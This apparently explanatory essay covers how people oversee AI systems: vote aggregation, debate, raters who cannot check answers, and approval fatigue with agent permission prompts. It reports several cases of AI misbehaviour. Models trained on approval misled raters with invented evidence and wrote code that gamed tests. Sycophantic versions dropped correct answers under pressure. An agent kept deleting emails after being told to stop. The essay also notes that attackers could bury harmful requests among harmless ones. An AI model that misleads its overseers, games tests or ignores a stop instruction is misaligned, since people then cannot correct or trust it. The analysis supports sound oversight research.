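The gains are large, but they come mostly from the debate. About 61% of the individual answers that went into these votes were already right, so counting votes added only one or two percentage points, and weighting them added about three more. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 72 groups. If that was the sample size, weighting produced the right answer in only two more groups, which is far too few to show that weighting helps.

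People's reported confidence can indicate accuracy, but this depends on how they became confident. After a debate, people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, people's confidence rose while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. An agent that explains why its own plan is good is more like that adviser than a debate, so weighting answers by confidence could give the most weight to the people the agent has misled.

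Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. The workers in *Cicero* gained much more from arguing, but they hadn't just read a debate that covered the main points.

Discussion can also lead judges to copy one another instead of judging independently. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the same debates. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Forced agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven that mixed different models and personas improved from 58% to 64%. AI panels may not behave like families, but it is easy to have the relatives write down their answers before anyone speaks.

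### What a majority means on a question of value

Condorcet's argument applies only when there is a right answer that doesn't depend on what the raters say. When the relatives vote on whether the email is acceptable, the result shows what most of them prefer, and asking a hundred more would only give a more precise measure of the split.

A preference can still be a good basis for a decision. The family may agree that a majority can choose a cover picture but can't consent for the one cousin whose children are in the photographs.

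Splitting the question and polling several people can even produce a contradiction:

| | Will every photo survive? | Is the email acceptable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her brother | Yes | No | No |
| Her cousin | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the family accepts each part of the plan, but a majority rejects the plan as a whole. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same thing can happen on a panel of judges. The family has to decide beforehand whether to count votes on the parts or on the whole plan. In this case, they can at least settle the first part by opening the folder.

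### Choosing questions that avoid the error

Geoffrey Irving of AISI represents a human judge as a function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The function gives probabilities because the same person may answer differently on another day. For example, the woman's brother might have a 0.9 probability of saying that a smaller copy can go and a 0.1 probability of saying that it should stay.

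If he is more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one, his occasional mistakes are random, and asking him several times will reveal the right answer. But if the smaller copy is the one with the caption, he is systematically wrong, and asking again only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The solution is to ask a different question, such as "Which of these two has writing under it?" *AI safety via debate* (2018) contains an early form of this idea, that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge confidently.

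Often nobody knows which questions those are. For that case, Irving proposes assuming only that people are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions drawn from some distribution, μ. One AI system then argues for a claim, and an opponent may overrule the human's answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. The claim stands only if some argument for it holds whichever answers the opponent overrules. If there are twenty equally common questions and ε is 5%, the opponent can overrule one answer. An argument fails if it depends on a single answer, but holds if either of two separate answers is enough to support it.

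The weak point is μ. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally see, but AI systems trained to win their approval could steer them towards that 1%. Developers can see which questions the systems lead to, so they could estimate how often people err by having larger teams with more time answer a sample of those questions. This works for captions but not for the email, which has no answer key to compare with.

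### Ten reassuring results with one shared flaw

Even correct answers to well-chosen questions can mislead whoever combines them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues this about AI agents that do safety research. Ten papers might each give evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Someone who treats the papers as independent might conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

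In the archive example, suppose that half of all plans are flawed, and that each of ten checks passes every sound plan and half of the flawed ones. If the checks are independent, a plan that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed. But suppose the checks all use the same list of files, and there is a 10% chance that the list leaves out the captions, in which case every plan passes. A plan that passes all ten checks then has about a 9% chance of being flawed, and adding ninety more checks that use the same list would leave that chance at about 9%.

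The paper traces such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares assumptions and methods. Some are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others are hard to see. Relying on a few key papers would make the answers easier to combine, but someone would have to trust the agent's choice of papers. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though the paper leaves open how often this is true for safety research.

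It suggests borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where specialists draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which others. For the archive, a pencil sketch would be enough. If every arrow leads back to the agent's list of files, the woman should open a few pairs of pictures herself.

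## Judging outputs the rater cannot check

The woman can open a few pairs of pictures and see whether the smaller copies have captions. She can't check the link's permissions the same way, because she doesn't understand the settings page. She still has to answer, so she relies on what she can judge. The plan is clearly written, the agent seems confident, its last three plans went well, and she has always assumed that shared links are private.

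People who face a hard question often answer an easier one, usually without noticing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. Judging an answer by how well it is written can work quite well, since people who write carefully tend to think carefully too. But an AI system can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed AI answers that were assertive, long or flattering.

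### What a better question can and cannot do

If a rater has no idea which links are private, her sensitivity to private links is zero however the question is worded. Asking what could go wrong may make her nervous enough to refuse more plans, but she will refuse plans with private links at the same rate as plans with public ones.

A rater who judges plans by appearance has some ability to tell good plans from bad ones if the good ones usually look better. She loses that ability when the agent presents every plan equally well.

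A different question can at least show that she lacks the knowledge. If the designer asks on the screen, "How do you know that only your relatives can open the link?", she may write "It says so" or "I'd have to ask my son." The designer can then send that part of the plan to someone who can check it.

### An encouraging experiment and a second look at it

One hope is that the AI system can itself supply the knowledge the rater lacks. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by having people answer difficult four-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and people had only five minutes for each QuALITY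 question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, although the study was small. The results for each task come from four people who answered 100 questions with help and 100 without. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did far better than the rest without help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which taught people when to trust the model. People overseeing a model in ordinary use rarely get such feedback.

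Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the conversations to find out where the gains came from. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. These results count somewhat against Bowman and colleagues' suggestion that people did well by cross-examining the assistant, but they don't prove that cross-examination was useless, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. They fit a simpler strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's.

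A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the MMLU questions and guess the rest, with a one in four chance of being right. Their score of 57.2% then implies

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.572

so k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer to the other 57% of questions, and the model is right about 57.2% of those, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76. The actual score was 75.4%, so people could have done this well without ever spotting a mistake in an answer they couldn't have given themselves.

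The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, a little below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of the conversation and accuracy on that task. People could also check the assistant against the story, and some did so by asking it for a quotation and then looking that up.

Answering what you know and trusting the model for the rest is a sensible way to pass an exam. It stops working as oversight once the model is right about everything the rater knows, because she then has nothing to correct and accepts all its mistakes about everything else.

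### When people know almost nothing about the subject

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer alone. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 75%. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

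In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, spending about seven minutes per question chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Before the chat, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who had only chatted were right 69% of the time and those who had also read the arguments were right 73% of the time, a difference that was not significant. The group that only chatted did significantly worse than the model would have done alone.

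Each person had one question that the model got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes how people reached the correct answers. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer.

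If we treat the model's original answers as the items under review, H is 0.38. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that F is about 0.18, so d' is about 0.6. People therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not much. Those who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong. This finding is promising but tentative, because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

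The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For instance, to help them check a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", GPT-4 suggested looking up two Lojban verbs.

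The research questions GPT-4 suggested didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, the group with suggestions did slightly worse. That difference disappeared among the other 39, who received a bonus for right answers and had slightly different instructions.

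A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw only GPT-4's answer. If each answer independently had a 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. One would expect a spread as narrow as 4 points if most people had copied the same answers, although questions that were easy or hard for everyone would also narrow it. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

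### Finding nothing wrong

More worryingly, when GPT-4's answer was wrong, people became more confident in it after reading it, and more confident still after 20 minutes of research. One participant, who ended up more confident in a wrong answer, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Finding nothing against an answer is evidence for it only to the extent that the search would have found something. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a non-expert's research never contradicts a right answer and contradicts only 20% of wrong ones. If she finds no contradiction, the probability that the AI is right should rise only slightly:

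0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.79

A specialist who would contradict 80% of wrong answers could raise her confidence in an answer to 94% if she found nothing wrong with it. A non-expert has to know how good her search for errors is, which is hard in a subject she doesn't understand.

Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but on average her confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the example, it goes to 79% in four cases out of five and to zero in the fifth, for an average of 63%. An average rise therefore suggests a mistake in people's reasoning, and Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. However, GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and some of these may have been questions that would mislead any beginner with a search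 engine.

The researchers also warn that a rater may be biased toward agreeing before she sees any answer if she expects a powerful AI system to say that it is safe and knows that it is usually right.

### Accuracy and approval

A rater who can't check an answer can still say whether she liked the conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied what raises such ratings. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, four personalities. They told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. They told two others to be agreeable, one mildly and one strongly, and gave the standard version no special instructions.

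The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. All four did about equally well on neutral exam questions. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three topics with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales:

| Version | Right on neutral questions | Right after pressure from the user | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
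|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | | |
| Standard | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The version that most often kept its correct answers under pressure got the lowest ratings, and people trusted it less than the standard version. The other three got similar ratings, even though one was still right 60% of the time after pressure and another only 9%. A company choosing a model by user satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the standard version to the strongly agreeable one.

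This doesn't show that people approve of wrong answers when they see them, because the discussions were about stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, where there was usually no wrong answer. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

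The objective version may still have made people think. Participants became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the standard version, although the overall test for differences between the versions fell just short of significance. People who became less sure may have learned something from the conversation even if they gave it a middling rating.

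In a second study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to improve two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Their emails improved by similar amounts with every version, according to an AI grader. The task was easy, so it may not show what happens when somebody needs criticism.

### Training on approval

If developers train a model on people's approval, the model can learn to exploit whatever people use in place of correctness. In simplified form, the score that a reward model gives to an answer x is

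r(x) = a·C(x) + b·P(x)

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, P is how persuasive it is, and a and b are how much each counts. Training can raise the score by making answers more correct or more persuasive. If the model can't find the right answer, or the reward model can't recognise it, only persuasion is left.

Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer QuALITY questions about stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to test a program. The researchers reported that training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. On the story questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with another.

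The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. When training the model to write programs, the researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed people's tests but failed others.

A later check casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories to about a tenth of their usual length. In 86% to 88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The model therefore had little chance of raising C in the formula, and the reward model had no way to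 reward it for doing so.

Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues used full stories, a newer model and a reasoning step. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the full stories explain most of the improvement, but not the whole difference from the original result. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. They don't dispute the general danger, which they say has occurred in products trained on users' feedback.

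The measurements of people still show how badly raters with little time can do against a model trained to persuade. They are much weaker evidence that developers' usual methods produce such a model. The flawed reward model is also a good example of a rater that can't check, because it was given the argument but not the story and could score the argument only by how it sounded.

### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

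Developers also use AI to help raters directly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI system was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and whether a claim was true.

Without help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

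The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| Questions | No help: right | Several possible answers: right | Question in parts: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
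| Those the model got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Seeing Sonnet's suggested answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, but it led them to correct far fewer of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. People without help would get about 127 of these right, and people who saw its answers only about 71. The people who saw its answers made up for this by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right.

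The results for agents' plans are especially relevant to approval screens. With help, people missed more unsafe plans and wrongly rejected fewer safe ones, so at least part of the change was that they became more willing to approve plans. A user might welcome fewer interruptions and never learn that they had approved more unsafe plans.

Seeing alternatives wasn't enough for people to reliably find the right answer. In the questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. When Gemini split questions about cultural knowledge into parts, it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of adding their own.

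The researchers didn't design these comparisons to show cause and effect, so differences between the people or sessions may explain some of the decline. They also compared people's answers with the models' separate answers to the same questions, not with the advice each person saw. But the decline appeared with both kinds of help, and a designer might reasonably try either.

The researchers also could not recover the lost corrections afterwards. They tried many ways of using confidence and other signals to choose between the human answer and the AI's. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

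### Debates and opposing beliefs

A debate between two AI systems gives the rater a reason to doubt each answer. Recchia and colleagues cite studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate with a stronger adviser because they agreed with it more often.

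The adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so anyone who always accepted its answer would score 50%. An ordinary assistant gives its best answer. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, always accepting that answer would score 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges, helped by debate or a similar method, had outscored a leading model that gave its best answer.

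When Kenton and colleagues (2024) made this harder comparison with weak AI models as judges, debate had no consistent overall advantage, but it helped when the stronger model was wrong. This matches what Recchia and colleagues found when people read arguments for both answers. Help with wrong answers may be useful for oversight even if average accuracy doesn't change.

Debate is less easily made useful when people already have strong views, because they can judge a claim by whether it fits their beliefs instead of whether it is true. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with a single adviser for people who held differing beliefs about COVID-19. They used 121 difficult-to-judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, and concluded that debate helps.

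Including people with different beliefs matters because a group that shares a belief can look well informed by luck. If most of the claims in a test happen to fit that belief, its members will score well without considering any evidence, while people with the opposite belief will fail. It is also not enough for the two groups to agree more after hearing the AI, since a persuasive adviser could convince both of something false. The most telling result is how often people correctly judge claims that go against their own beliefs.

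### When help worked

People can benefit from AI help when they know something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI at the task, the two together did better than either alone. The woman is in this position with the captions, but not with the permissions.

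Help also works better when it gives people something they can check, as the quotations from the QuALITY stories did. Shi and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues found people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Criticism of an answer should also help if it points to a particular line the rater can test. The suggestions in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment instead pointed people towards further research, which many couldn't complete or interpret.

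It may also matter when the rater sees the assistant's answer. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants asked the assistant for individual facts before they asked for its answer. One wrote, "This helped me not get primed into believing false answers." Shi and colleagues suggest getting a person's own judgement before showing any advice, but they haven't tested this on their questions. Asking first can't help someone who has no basis for a judgement, but it would record that she was guessing.

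People with AI help can also become more accurate simply because the AI is better than they are. On Shi and colleagues' questions about bias and fairness, where the model was often right when people were wrong, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Such gains are useful for getting right answers, but a person who has learned to agree with the AI adds very little when the aim is to catch its mistakes.

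For the archive, the agent could create the link but wait before emailing it. The screen could then prompt the woman to open it in a browser where she isn't signed in. If the pictures appear, anyone else who has the link can see them too.

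## Approving many requests in a row

Suppose the agent asks the woman for permission before deleting each picture. She reads the first request carefully and opens both files before clicking "approve". By the 200th request, she recognises the box by its shape and clicks before reading the file name.

The question is the same for each request, but she now has more reasons to say yes. Nearly all the earlier requests were sound, and approving closes the box, while rejecting means explaining what she wants instead or doing the job herself. She also notices at once if she rejects a sound deletion, because the agent stops, but if she approves a harmful one, she may not find out until somebody looks for the missing picture. Satisficing can lead her to approve a single request quickly, but over a long series she also comes to believe that quick approval works.

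Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's loss of attention to what they approve. Habituation is psychologists' term for a response that weakens as something keeps recurring. Rest should relieve tiredness but may not break a habit of clicking "approve".

### Forty harmful requests in 20,000

Imagine an office worker whose agent asks for permission 100 times a day for 200 working days. Of the 20,000 requests, 40 are harmful, about one a week. The worker starts with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Later, detection falls to 10%, which could happen in at least two ways:

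| What the worker does | Harmful requests stopped (of 40) | Sound requests rejected (of 19,960) | Share of rejections that were needed | Share of requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 24 | 998 | 2.3% | 94.9% |
| Reads one in six and approves the rest | 4 | 166 | 2.3% | 99.1% |
| Reads every request but rejects only the most alarming | 4 | 15 | 21% | 99.9% |
| Makes no mistakes | 40 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% |

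Even when the worker reads every request, about 98% of the rejections are needless, or about 42 for every harmful action stopped. Before counting the reading time, reading them all is worthwhile only if a harmful action is more than 42 times as bad as a needless rejection. At ten seconds per request, the reading takes 56 hours.

When detection falls to 10%, 36 harmful actions pass instead of 16. But accuracy rises from 95% to at least 99% because there are far fewer false alarms, so a manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would think the worker had improved.

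The starting rates are realistic for an alert non-expert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved 94.1% of the required ones. But 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants encountered such actions often.

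People can be worse at spotting something simply because it is rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's later experiments suggest that this was mainly because people became more willing to say that no target was there, as in the third row of the table. Commands differ from pictures, but an approver who almost never sees a harmful request has the same reason to stop looking.

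### Warnings before AI agents

People clicked through security messages long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an Android app. Of those surveyed, 3% could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell tested versions of a consent box on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool and found that people were more likely to accept when the box looked like a familiar licence agreement.

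But people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt studied 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and a third of Firefox's. The browsers had different users as well as different designs, so design may not explain the whole gap.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that agents inherit these problems and add another: the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, someone who lets an agent move family pictures into a folder at request 30 may have forgotten that the agent shared that folder at request 12.

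### From approving each step to stepping in

The most detailed records of how approval changes with experience come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of its users write software, so many know more about the agent's actions than a non-expert rater would. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, but they could turn this off.

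| Experience | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 sessions | Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% |
| 750 sessions | Same | Over 40% |
| About 10 sessions | Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% |
| More experienced users | Same | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often, but they still left about 91% of turns alone.

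Some of the rise in interruptions could occur because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by rejecting one, so they have to interrupt it. People who disliked the agent also probably left long before their 750th session. And interruptions are a poor measure of how many dangers users catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

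Stepping in works well when the user can see a mistake developing and undo it, but badly when the mistake is a deletion that takes a second. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%, but the two figures may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish a trend.

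Anthropic suspects that many users click reflexively, but the approval rate alone can't show this. In the office worker example, someone who made no mistakes would approve 99.8% of requests, and someone who rejected 3% would reject 15 times as many requests as there were harmful ones. Interpreting a real approval rate requires knowing how many requests were harmful and which of those the users rejected.

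Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are able to say no. The difference between 3% and 39% doesn't measure fatigue either, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for a better version.

Anthropic also ran a more informative test, in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was about permissions. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

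The post doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary commands (their false alarm rate). If they rejected 3% throughout, as users do, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.9 early on and 0.2 after 50 prompts. But if they also rejected fewer ordinary commands over time, they might only have become more willing to approve.

The study has other limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. People whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Anthropic was also about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low, and an approver who doesn't understand commands is unlikely to do better.

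An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request behind hundreds of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

### Trust or habit?

Reviewers of finished code show a slower change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

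Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these records best, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their code was reasonable. Fewer comments are consistent with both explanations, because a reviewer who is happy with the code also has less to write.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured how varied, specific and constructive the comments were and found no steady decline in any of four measures. This weakens the case for carelessness, since the reviewers who still commented seem to have kept reading. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) points out that people may also learn with practice when to trust a tool, following it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

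So a rising approval rate is a reason to test people's detection, as Anthropic did, rather than proof that it has fallen.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires, which is a broader claim than that people get tired.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what is happening, yet she is still expected to take over when it fails. Agents add to the problem by producing more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can read. The person checking the agent also benefits from approving its requests.

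The paper then describes a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on tired people's approvals learns to produce plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns designers that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than stable preferences. A system that learned from a 97% approval rate might stop asking about deletions.

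To interrupt this loop, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that at high-stakes moments the user answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before approving. She could also record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. The experiments that required people to give reasons offer some support for such questions, but the one on AI plans showed each person only five plans. After five hundred plans, people may well just paste in "looks fine". The questions also have to be rare, because 20,000 answers at 30 seconds each would take 167 hours.

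The paper answers three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** It replies that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent needs its user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** It partly agrees, but says that tired people don't read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can replace rest or give an unqualified person the right skills.
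- **Better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary.** It replies that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on tired people's preferences could reward the wrong behaviour.

Anthropic's records partly support the first objection, since experienced users do change how they supervise. But adaptation over hundreds of sessions doesn't help someone whose attention fades after 50 prompts. The second reply is persuasive for long series of approvals, where people lack attention more than information.

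The broader claim about lost abilities has less support. The paper contains no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites comes from other activities, such as writing essays with an AI. A non-expert may also have little relevant skill to lose. The main danger for her is that she stops noticing the few things she could have judged, such as a picture she would want to keep.

### Four remedies

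| Remedy | What people have tested on AI approvals |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Standing rules reduced requests, but people blocked fewer unwanted actions |
| Sorting by risk | Automated checks caught far more dangerous commands than people did |
| Varied prompts | The evidence comes from security warnings |
| Planted test items | Anthropic used one to measure attention, without testing whether such items improve it |

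The crudest way to reduce approval requests is to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, people had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't explained what the command would do; some involved both. The sample includes only reported problems, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

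Yan tested a more careful method, in which people set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the share of actions beyond the task that people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action.

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules themselves weren't too permissive. But when the agent asked about unwanted actions, people approved two thirds of them. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. However, Yan added some participants only to the group with rules, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Some of the "unwanted" actions may also have been welcome. When people had to decide on each action separately, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight,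 although nobody had asked it to.

Sorting requests by risk limits checks to the ones that matter. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project and actions that only read files, and an AI model checks everything else. In Anthropic's test with the paid testers, this check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their answers would hardly have helped.

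An earlier version did less well on real mistakes. When Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what employees wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At these rates, it would stop about 33 of the 40 harmful actions in the example and block about 80 sound ones.

A designer could also use the software to choose which requests a person sees. The first stage of Anthropic's check missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Of the 20,000 requests, it would pass on about 1,730, including 37 harmful ones. If the office worker still had a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, they would stop about 22 harmful actions and 85 sound ones. They would stop nearly as many harmful actions as before while reading nine requests a day instead of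 100. The false alarm rate might be higher, though, because the flagged requests look more suspicious.

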